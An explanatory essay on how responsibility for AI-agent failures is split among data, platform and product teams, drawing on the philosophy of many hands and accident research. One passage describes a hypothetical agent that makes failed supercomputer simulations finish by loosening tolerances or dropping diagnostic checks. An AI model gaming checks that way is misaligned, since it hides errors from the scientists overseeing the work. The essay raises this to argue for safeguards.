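# Who Is Accountable When AI Systems Fail: Data, Platform and Product Teams in AI Deployments

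## How an AI agent is built and who works on each part

Accountability for AI failures concerns who must answer when an AI system causes harm, and to whom. Courts and regulators settle part of that question, but companies settle another part much earlier, often unintentionally, when they divide the work of building and running the system among teams. One team supplies data, another supplies the model and connects it to other software, and a third decides what the system is for. A failure can result from their combined work in a way that no team foresaw or had the job of preventing. Philosophers call this general difficulty the problem of many hands, and safety researchers use the term organizational accidents for failures caused by decisions spread across an organization.

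### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, files, browsers or payment systems. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, tools and instructions. Microsoft's *AI agent adoption*, guidance for companies starting to use agents, adds memory and retrieval, meaning the documents and records the agent consults. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, also includes the parts that keep an agent safe: access controls, automatic checks on the agent's behaviour, points at which a person must approve an action, and logs.

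These parts work in a loop. The model takes in its instructions and the user's request, then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up an order. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer, an error occurs or the agent reaches its step limit.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to choose its own steps toward a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. In many companies, the team that decides whether an agent may act without asking is not the team that sets its tools and permissions.

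### From training data to monitoring

Three kinds of team do most of the work of building and running an AI agent. The data team collects, labels, cleans and maintains the data that the system is trained on or retrieves. The platform team supplies and runs the model, computing infrastructure, tools, credentials and monitoring. The product team decides what the system is for and how much it can do on its own, writes its instructions, and releases it to users.

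Firms organize this work differently. A small or heavily regulated firm may put one central team in charge of everything. A larger one may split the work between platform teams and the teams that run each application, as Microsoft describes for cloud computing. Or it may let separate groups build agents with no shared code or list of tools, as *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes. "Data, platform and product" is a simplification, since one engineer at a start-up may do all three jobs. The "forward-deployed engineers" described in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) also don't fit neatly into one of these teams, because they join a customer's team to design and deliver a system there.

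With that caution in mind, here is the usual division of work at an AI lab, which trains its own model, and at a company that buys access to one.

| Stage | At an AI lab | At a company that buys the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data team gathers and cleans training data | Data team maintains the documents and records the agent consults |
| Model | Research and platform teams train and run it | Platform team connects to the lab's model, often after the product team has chosen it |
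| Tools and credentials | Platform team builds tools and isolated test environments | Platform team connects company systems and issues credentials |
| Instructions | Product team writes default instructions | Product team writes instructions for the task |
| Testing | Evaluation teams test the model, product teams the finished product | Product developers test, often alongside other work |
| Release | Senior managers approve it, product team carries it out | Product team, sometimes after a security review |
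| Monitoring | Platform team watches for faults and misuse across customers | Platform team keeps logs, product team follows complaints |

Work on an AI agent begins at a lab, long before anyone has a task in mind for it. The lab's data team assembles huge amounts of text and other material. The lab trains a model on this material, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Few other companies do this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on three families of model: GPT, Claude and Gemini. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams, found that 70% of agents in production used an off-the-shelf model with written instructions and no retraining (cited in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, 2026).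 The buyer's data team, unlike the lab's, therefore looks after the handbooks, price lists and customer records that the agent consults while it works.

A tool is software that the model can call, such as a search of the order database or a function that sends a payment. A credential is the digital key that makes the other system accept the call. IMDA advises companies to give an agent the least access its task requires, to tie its identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and to keep its permissions within those of the human who authorises it. It also advises them to block any tool the agent should never use rather than rely on a written instruction, which a model may fail to follow. This advice gives the platform team control of the strongest safeguards, though the product team usually knows better which actions would hurt customers or the business.

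The product team writes the agent's instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI suggests basing them on existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents, and using a model to turn help-centre articles into numbered steps. An error in one of these documents can therefore become an instruction to the agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues that instructions always leave gaps because foreseeing every situation would be impossibly costly.

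Testing should catch problems that the separate teams miss. IMDA recommends that companies test the whole workflow under realistic conditions, and test agents both individually and together. Many companies appear to do less. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 19 (70.4%) relied on developers who tested as a side task, and 7 (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for judging their agents. The sample is small, but it suggests that at many firms nobody's main job is to check whether the whole system works. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), which draws on 20 interviews at 12 organizations that build software-engineering agents, suggests that as code becomes easier to write, the bottlenecks move to specification, evaluation, coordination and maintenance. Much of this work falls between teams.

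A careful release goes in stages. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's government digital services, gave agentic coding assistants to its own staff in October 2025, for use on lower-risk systems only. It did not let the assistants connect to external tool servers while it worked on central logging, and then began to extend them to other agencies. After release, monitoring has to keep up with changes to the system. Suppliers update models and safety layers while buyers alter documents and prompts, according to *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications. The system that a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. A lab can change the behaviour of a customer's agent without having seen it, and 63% of the companies in the *AlphaEval* survey had low confidence that model updates improved their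 products. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete view of such a system's behaviour or risk.

### Accountability, responsibility, risk ownership and decision rights

People often use these terms interchangeably. The differences are easiest to see in a familiar place, such as a public swimming pool.

Accountability, as the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it, is an obligation to explain a decision or outcome to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The pool's manager is accountable to the town council, which can demand an explanation after an accident and end the manager's contract. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) use this definition to ask who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They also note that the accountable person need not have caused the harm directly.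 An organization may choose someone because of their rank or their ability to explain what happened.

Responsibility can mean a duty to do something or blame for something that has already happened. A lifeguard has a duty to watch the deep end, and deserves blame if a swimmer gets into trouble while the lifeguard is looking at a phone.

A risk owner is a named person who must keep a particular risk within agreed limits and answer for it. At the pool, this might be the technician who keeps the chlorine level within a set range all summer. A decision right is the recognized authority to make a particular decision. For example, the lifeguard may order everyone out of the water without asking the manager first.

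One person can have some of these and lack the others. Suppose the technician finds far too much chlorine in the water while the manager, the only person who may close the pool, is away. The technician then owns a risk without the decision right needed to contain it. A company creates the same problem when it makes someone answerable for an agent without giving them the authority to switch it off.

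### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, a kitchen appliance retailer puts an agent in charge of refund requests. The figures are also invented.

In March the retailer cut its refund period from 90 days to 30. The data team added the new policy to the documents that the agent searches and kept the old one, because the old terms still covered anything bought before March. By the end of June the last of those purchases had passed 90 days and the old policy was no longer needed, but nobody had set a date for removing it.

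The platform team gave the agent a credential that could refund any order up to its full price. The payment system offered only one refund permission, which human support staff had used for years without trouble, and a narrower version would have taken months to build.

The product team instructed the agent to settle complaints in one conversation and to bring in a person only if the customer asked for one. Customers had been waiting four days for an answer, and the retailer was losing them over sums that hardly mattered to it.

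In October a customer asked to return a blender after 70 days. The agent searched the documents, retrieved the 90-day policy and paid the refund. The customer mentioned this on a forum for bargain hunters. Over a long weekend the agent paid 4,000 refunds, averaging $150, to people whose 30-day return window had expired, costing the retailer $600,000. No alarm went off, because every payment used a valid credential, matched a genuine company document and left the customer satisfied.

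The loss depended on all three choices. If the old policy had not been among its documents, the agent would have found only the 30-day rule and had no grounds to pay. If the payment system had checked purchase dates, the refunds would have failed whatever the agent had retrieved. If the instructions had sent older orders to a person, a support worker would probably have noticed the mistake on the first morning. Each choice was harmless on its own, since an old document cannot issue refunds and the support staff had held the same broad permission without giving money away.

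The details of the retailer's case are ordinary. OpenAI names refund approval as a typical job for an agent. IMDA's collected cases include Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent for filling in security questionnaires tended to give inaccurate answers when its document store held expired versions. The company's engineers fixed this by recording how documents related to one another and when each expired. OpenAI also recommends human oversight for large refunds, which is sensible but would not have helped the retailer, because each of its refunds was small.

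The danger that the agent would pay money the retailer did not owe was a cross-stage risk, one that arises from the combined work of two or more teams and that no single team can see or control. Who should have been responsible for it?

The product manager is the obvious candidate for accountability. At PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, an agent that drafts reports has a "use case owner" who remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. IMDA's sample division of duties also makes product teams responsible for designing, testing and monitoring agents, and it does not mention a data team. But the retailer's product manager had no reason to know that the payment system ignored purchase dates, and no authority over the document store. The head of payments could have capped the agent's refunds but did not know the refund policy had changed. The data team knew about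 both policies but did not know that software would pay customers based on them. The executive to whom all three teams report had the authority to make every decision required but, with dozens of other systems to look after, was very unlikely to hear about one old document.

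## Why responsibility gets lost when many people contribute

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, which makes it hard to call any one of them morally responsible for the results. Responsibility here mostly means blame after the event. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. In the case of the refund agent, this would mean blaming either an executive who had never heard of the old policy or everyone in three teams equally.

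In 2015, the philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more strictly than Thompson. According to a review of their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think it arises only when one can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any member responsible. A better investigation may find a responsible person who is merely hard to identify, but if no such person exists, the firm can only change how it divides the work.

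Van de Poel and his co-authors apply the problem of many hands to organized groups, to people acting jointly, and to "occasional collections", whose members share no aim but could reasonably be expected to organize to prevent a harm. Three teams in one firm are an organized group. A lab, the retailer that buys its model and the company that supplies the payment software may be only an occasional collection, with nobody in charge of all of them. They also describe a version of the problem for each of five senses of responsibility: virtue, obligation, accountability, blame and liability. A firm can therefore solve one version and still have another. For example, it may compensate every customer its AI agent harms and still have nobody whose duty is to prevent the next case.

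### What blame requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person helped to cause the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act differently. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which Cooper and colleagues summarize, also requires that the person did something wrong. Dividing work among teams makes all four conditions harder to meet.

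When a failure has many contributors, people usually still caused it, but the causes are spread across so many of them that nobody stands out. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses over two years, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others.

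The ordinary test of causation, whether the harm would have happened without a person's action, can give strange answers in organizations. Suppose a release needs approval from either of two managers, and both approve it. Neither approval was necessary, so by this test neither manager caused the release. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a looser test, under which an action is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. By this test both managers caused the release, since either approval would have been enough without the other.

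Knowledge is easier to lose when many people contribute. TU Delft's applied ethics lesson *The Problem of Many Hands* presents a hypothetical case in which a new fire-resistant material passes from a laboratory researcher to a designer of firefighters' clothing, the fire brigade director who hired the designer, and the worker who cleans the clothes. It turns out that the material can become carcinogenic. In such a chain, the researcher may understand the chemistry while only the cleaner knows how people treat the clothes.

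Sometimes people who have the right information defer to someone they assume knows more. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook it for a military aircraft. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, their captains didn't challenge the *Vincennes* because they assumed its advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

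Freedom to act depends on rank and job description. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argued in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* that engineers at AI companies may see their job as making a particular product safe, and expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to consider wider harms. Managers may see their duty as delivering good products and revenue. Ethicists hired to think about those harms may have only an advisory role and no real say, like the pool technician who could not close the pool. This is an argument about how companies tend to work, not a count of how many work this way.

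Wrongdoing is hard to establish because people judge work by the standards of a role, which usually cover only one part of a system. An engineer can follow all of the platform team's rules and still help cause a harm that no rule covers. Cooper and colleagues add that standards of care are harder to write when the people who build a component have little connection with the people who reuse it.

### Barriers in computing and machine learning

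The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied these ideas to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited for machine learning in their 2022 paper. One barrier is many hands, which occurs at several levels in software. No single person at the company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups write separate modules, the finished program depends on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in how it fits with the software.

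Nissenbaum's other barriers to accountability are ways of avoiding blame. Developers can call errors "bugs" and treat them as a natural hazard of programming. People can blame the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Software companies can claim strong ownership of their products while denying liability for them in the licence terms.

Machine learning makes it easier for responsibility to get lost and for errors to be excused. A company that builds on a pre-trained model inherits the work of everyone who made it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers expect about 60 wrong results in every 1,000, so when it misses a patient's tumour, they can reply that it is performing as promised. If accuracy then drops in use, they can call the drop a bug. Both explanations make the error seem unavoidable, although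 people chose the model, the data and the acceptable error rate. Even the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a system detects tumours, and developers often attribute such differences to chance.

The 2022 paper treats these problems as solvable. Many researchers treated racial and sexual discrimination by algorithms as a fault to correct rather than an unavoidable result of biased data. The paper also describes tracing a harm through layers of reused models as a technical challenge that people can meet. Its proposal to audit each stage of development, not only the finished system, should help show who did what. It would help less with risks that arise across stages, since each stage may pass its own audit.

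A different problem that often goes by a similar name is the "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. It grows as machines become more complex and people become less able to control them directly. He argued that the less control people have over what a machine does, the less they can reasonably be held responsible for it. This gap comes from the machine's unpredictability and would exist even if one person had built the machine alone. The problem of many hands comes from the division of work and can arise even in an office that uses only paper files. An AI agent can have both problems, and solving one does not solve the other. For example, naming an owner for every part does not make the agent predictable.

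### A launch that every reviewer opposed

In this invented case, the machine plays no part and everyone does their job honestly. A firm will release an agent only if its data are sound, its permissions are safe and its instructions are adequate. Three reviewers vote on each condition, and the majority decides.

| | Data sound? | Permissions safe? | Instructions adequate? | Reviewer's own view of the launch |
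|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the firm launches the agent. Yet each reviewer believes a different condition has failed, and all three would have said no if asked directly whether to launch.

Unanimous opposition of this kind can arise with three conditions but not with two. A condition passes only if at most one of the three reviewers votes against it, so two conditions that pass can draw at most two objections, and at least one reviewer must be satisfied with both. The same reasoning holds for a committee of any size. An agent built by a data team, a platform team and a product team has at least three conditions.

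Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit used it in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right. If the review committee adopted the majority view on every question, it would believe both that all the conditions for launch were met and that the firm should not launch. To be consistent, it must overrule its own majority on at least one question, so its view can't be just the sum of its members' views. Duijf and Van De Putte place List and Pettit among those who think that such a procedure can leave a responsibility void, where no member is responsible for the group's decision. Pettit has called this a problem of "no hands".

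Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider conclusions like this too quick. In their view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and had a reasonable way to make their contribution less likely. Each reviewer had such a way. Reviewer A could have stopped the launch by voting against the permissions as well as the instructions. B already opposed the permissions, so that condition would have failed two votes to one. B and C could have done something similar. Braham and van Hees argue that the void appears only if one assumes that voting against one's real opinion is wrong.

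In a safety review, there is good reason to assume that reviewers report what they believe. Suppose reviewer A thinks the permissions are fine but the instructions are unsafe. If A reports that the permissions are unsafe in order to stop the launch, the platform team may spend a month repairing them while the instructions stay as they are. A could instead object openly to the launch. If the process allows this and A keeps quiet, A deserves some of the blame. If the review form has only three boxes and nobody will listen to anything else, much of the blame should go to whoever designed the review.

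The firm could add a final question asking each reviewer whether to launch. That would have prevented this release, but the committee could not have told any team what to repair, because every condition had majority support. The firm could instead let a single objection block a condition. This would give the teams a clear list of repairs, but it would also let one overcautious reviewer hold up the product.

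### The price of sharing a decision

Braham and van Hees also proved that no way of sharing a decision completely avoids these difficulties. Besides voids, they consider fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Their example is a university committee choosing among Ben and Alice, who both study the theory of voting, and Charlie, a statistical economist. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair, who voted for Ben, breaks it in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a voting theorist but not for hiring a man, while the member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for hiring a man but not for hiring a voting theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

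The theorem covers decisions with at least three possible outcomes, such as launching an agent, delaying it or launching it with limits. Unless one person can always force any outcome (a "dictator", in the technical sense), the procedure will in some circumstances produce either a void or fragmented responsibility. Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship and prefer fragmentation to voids, because a void would let culpable managers escape blame for corporate disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. But fragmentation makes it harder to see who is responsible for what, and it can lead to arguments over whose part mattered most.

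The theorem shows that some combination of choices leads to trouble, but not how often this happens, and it covers every feature of an outcome, including trivial ones. Braham and van Hees had earlier argued that voids are unlikely in committees. They are less reassuring about people who act separately, which is closer to how teams build an agent. In one of their examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central, and they go to different places. Neither could have made a missed meeting less likely, so neither is responsible for it. Voids can also arise when everyone has a false but justified belief about the situation, and the teams behind the refund agent were close to this position. But teams in the same firm can usually ask one another what they are doing, so their ignorance is harder to excuse than the friends'.

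### Whether the firm's liability is enough

One could reply that nothing important is missing in any of these cases, because the firm is liable. Customers can sue it and regulators can fine it. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) acknowledges the appeal of this view, which avoids blaming individuals unfairly and reaches the party best able to pay compensation and carry out reforms. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) states the objection that nobody looks for accountability inside an autopilot or a medical device either, and that the law holds the people and organizations behind the device responsible.

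The objection is right about compensation. A customer who has lost money doesn't need to know which team made the mistake. For some harms, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which makes a firm pay even if nobody can prove fault, because otherwise the victims bear the cost as bad luck.

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks the objection is partly right but replies that a firm must build accountability into the system before the system acts. One of the paper's examples is an agent that rescues failed physics simulations on a supercomputer. The agent could make a simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, either of which might hide evidence that the physics is wrong. The institution's liability gives its managers a reason to prevent this, but it does not stop the simulation from running. Somebody has to limit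 what the agent can change, send risky changes to an independent reviewer and keep records that let people undo them. DeBardeleben would ask for much less where an agent can only read files.

The threat of large damages may be enough to make a company assign those duties for harms its managers already foresee. It is much less likely to work for a cross-stage risk, because the managers who would assign the duty don't know that the risk exists. Thompson adds that a penalty on an organization still falls on people inside it. If the organization treats all of them as equally guilty, or excuses all of them, nobody has a particular reason to act differently next time. None of these sources tests whether firms that turn liability into named duties have fewer failures. Their argument rests on how incentives ought to work, but it is hard to see how a fine alone would have led the retailer's data team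 to delete an old document.

### Thompson's defence of personal responsibility

Thompson held that individuals can be blamed even in large organizations. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, and many of the excuses officials offer do not remove that responsibility.

Thompson rejects the common excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. The claim is often true in an organization, where one employee can replace another. But if it excuses the first person, it must also excuse the replacement, and then the replacement's replacement, until nobody is responsible.

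Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson argues that executives can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it exactly, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. This also narrows the gap that Matthias described, because a team that can't predict what an agent will do on a given day may still know that agents sometimes follow outdated documents.

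Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Aristotle's sea captain must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, but the captain still decides. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, would judge people by the alternatives they really had. By that standard, an engineer who could only have resigned deserves less blame than a manager who could have delayed the release. Thompson also points out that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a larger share of the compensation.

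It also helps to ask a narrower question. Investigators may find no single person who caused the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but they are much more likely to identify the managers who let engineers use riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards allowed.

Even so, Thompson concedes that the damage in such disasters is greater than all the individual faults put together. To assign responsibility for the rest, he asks who was in charge of the organization's structure rather than who caused the harm. Past designers are hard to hold responsible because a structure is often the work of many people over many years, some of whom have left. He therefore proposes appointing named overseers to watch for future defects in the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the disaster.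 Thompson wants new posts or institutions for this work rather than an extra duty in an existing job, and he admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organization best tend to be its own staff or their friends. Before the Gulf spill, a single American agency was responsible for both promoting and regulating offshore drilling. The government later split the agency into three. A company creates a similar conflict on a smaller scale when it asks a product manager to judge whether the manager's own launch is safe.

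Overseers also need to know who decided what. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks chose not to assign individual blame and wrote instead that information "was not shared". Thompson objects that such a sentence doesn't show which office to redesign. He doesn't insist on publishing names, but he thinks investigators must know who made which decisions, and what alternatives they had, before they can separate personal mistakes from structural faults. The commission did recommend making one person, a national intelligence director, responsible for coordinating the agencies, but the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

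## What accident research says about failures between teams

Thompson's overseers would need to recognize defects in an organization before they cause harm. Researchers have studied such defects for decades in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and other dangerous work. They agree that many accidents begin long before anyone makes a visible mistake, but disagree about how many of these accidents a careful organization can prevent.

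### Latent conditions and layers of defence

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) assumes that even good people make mistakes, and asks why the organization's defences failed to contain them. He argues that after an accident, organizations usually make the mistake of looking for a careless or badly trained person, because blaming someone is satisfying and suits managers who would rather not examine their own decisions.

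Reason separates active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a slip, mistake or broken rule by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effects usually appear at once. A latent condition is a weakness left in the system by an earlier decision. It may do no harm for years, and the decision may have been sensible. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators violated plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems, which triggered the explosion. Reason considers these actions wrong, but adds that the Soviet Union had no culture of reporting and analysing near misses. Such a culture might have taught people where the limits of safe operation lay.

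Reason pictures an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice covers it. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

At the retailer with the refund agent, the outdated policy and the overly broad refund permission were both latent conditions. The case doesn't quite fit Reason's view that nearly all accidents combine latent conditions with active failures, because nobody at the retailer made a new mistake in October.

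Reason advises firms to look for latent conditions in advance, since they can rarely predict which mistake someone will make next. Finding these conditions depends on people being willing to report problems. He cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless, so a firm that punishes every lapse will mostly punish people who were not to blame, and will probably hear about fewer problems.

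### What a shared assumption does to layered checks

Extra layers of checking only help if they miss different faults. Suppose the data, platform and product teams each check an agent before release, and each check misses 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of faults get past all three checks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one assumption that all three teams share, such as the belief that every document the agent searches is up to date. Each check still misses 10% of faults, so each team's record looks the same as before. But because of the shared assumption, all three checks now miss the same 500 of every 10,000 faults. Each check also misses 500 of the other 9,500, but independently, so only one or two of those get past all three. In total, about 501 faults in 10,000, or 5%, get past every check, which is fifty times as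 many as when all the misses were independent.

| Checks, each missing 10% of faults | Faults that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 10 |
| Three checks that share an assumption | 501 |
| Four checks that share the assumption | 500 |
| Three checks that share it and a fourth that is independent of them | 50 |

An independent fourth check catches nine-tenths of the faults the other three let through, but a fourth team with the same blind spot as the others catches almost none of them. To find shared blind spots, a firm has to compare which faults each team misses, for instance by planting the same faults in the work each team checks, because separate error rates don't show whether the teams miss the same ones.

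Engineers call this kind of problem a common-cause failure. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami. Having three engines should protect an aircraft against the loss of one, but mechanics had left the rubber seals off the new oil plugs in every engine.

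### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. There were four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, by cutting back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

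In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow traces some accidents to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means trouble in one part spreads fast and leaves people little time or slack to respond. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expects it to have an accident eventually, however hard people try to prevent one. He calls such an accident "normal" because it is inherent in the system, even if it is rare.

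Perrow uses the label "normal accident" sparingly. He doesn't apply it to Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. A company that called every AI failure a normal accident would be misusing the theory, much as the developers Nissenbaum describes misuse the word "bug".

The theory also raises a problem about who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move quickly and only people at the top can see the whole system. But if the system is also complex, the people close to the work need control too, because only they can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. Perrow found no clear way to have both without redesigning the system and losing some efficiency.

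The retailer could have managed such a redesign. Its agent approved and paid each refund in one step, so errors became losses immediately. Holding each payment until the next working day would have loosened the coupling, and staff returning from the long weekend would have found thousands of odd claims before any had been paid.

### How safe practices drift

Perrow's theory describes a system at one moment. Other researchers have asked how an organization becomes more dangerous over time while its members believe they are behaving normally.

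*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold might weaken the O-rings, the rubber seals between booster segments. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and followed it consistently, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected the records to show that managers knowingly broke rules to stay on schedule.

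Hot gas had damaged O-rings on shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. Each time, engineers studied the damage and made a repair, and the shuttle kept returning safely, so they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) named this process the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone being reckless, because each decision seems reasonable compared with the one before it.

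Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, is that information can fail to reach the people who need it even though nobody is hiding it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration that worsened the normalization of deviance. Specialists know things that other departments don't, and a doubt an engineer expresses at length may be a single line by the time it reaches a senior manager.

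NASA then repeated the pattern. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam insulation had damaged its left wing during launch. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) reports that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission. When engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, managers refused because they had decided, without adequate data, that it would only need repair after landing. The shuttle programme's manager later said of the earlier foam strikes, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan had predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her 1996 book, though she didn't say when or how it would happen. Hers is one of the few theories here that has made a successful forecast.

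The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that practices tend to drift towards danger because managers press for lower costs and workers look for ways to lighten their workload. People feel both pressures constantly, but the limit of safe operation is much harder to see, so they may not notice they are approaching it until they have crossed it. In a passage from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), quoted by Leveson, he concludes that preventing one "root cause" would probably only delay the accident, because some other ordinary variation in behaviour would set it off later.

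Rasmussen's analyses included the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* near Zeebrugge, Belgium, which killed 193 people after the ship left harbour with its bow doors open. As Dulac and colleagues describe his analysis, separate groups made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers, timetables and the ship's operation, and none of them knew how their decisions affected the others. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, as at the retailer.

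In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook developed his theory of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a book about the shootdown. In his account, each group in an organization slowly replaces the written rules with local habits that suit its own work, while assuming that other groups still follow the rules. This can go on harmlessly for years, until an unusual day when the groups have to depend on one another.

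Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe controllers on a radar plane who were supposed to hand an aircraft over to a different controller when it entered the no-fly zone. They had stopped doing this with helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the edge of the zone and two handovers for a short visit seemed inefficient. On the day of the accident, the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the controller in charge of it did not know they were there. Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues disagree, because the controllers normally skipped the handover even when they sat side by side. If they are right, replacing the terminal would not have removed the danger.

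### When each controller expects the other to act

Nancy Leveson, who had also analysed the Therac-25 accidents, thinks that investigators pay too much attention to components that break. When the Mars Polar Lander crashed, its legs and software had both worked as their designers intended. The legs produced a false signal as they lowered during descent, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines.

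In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson starts with a safety constraint, a condition the system must always satisfy, and asks who or what enforces it. A person or program that controls a process needs a goal, a way to affect the process, an accurate model of how the process works, and feedback about its current state. The analyst asks the same questions at every level, from the machine to its operators, managers and the regulator.

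For the refund agent, the constraint might be that it pays a refund only if the policy for that purchase allows it. None of the three teams had everything needed to enforce this. The data team, for example, had an accurate model of the policies but no way to affect payments, while the product team's main feedback came from satisfied customers. Unlike an analysis that starts with the loss, this one could have given the same answer before the agent paid any refunds.

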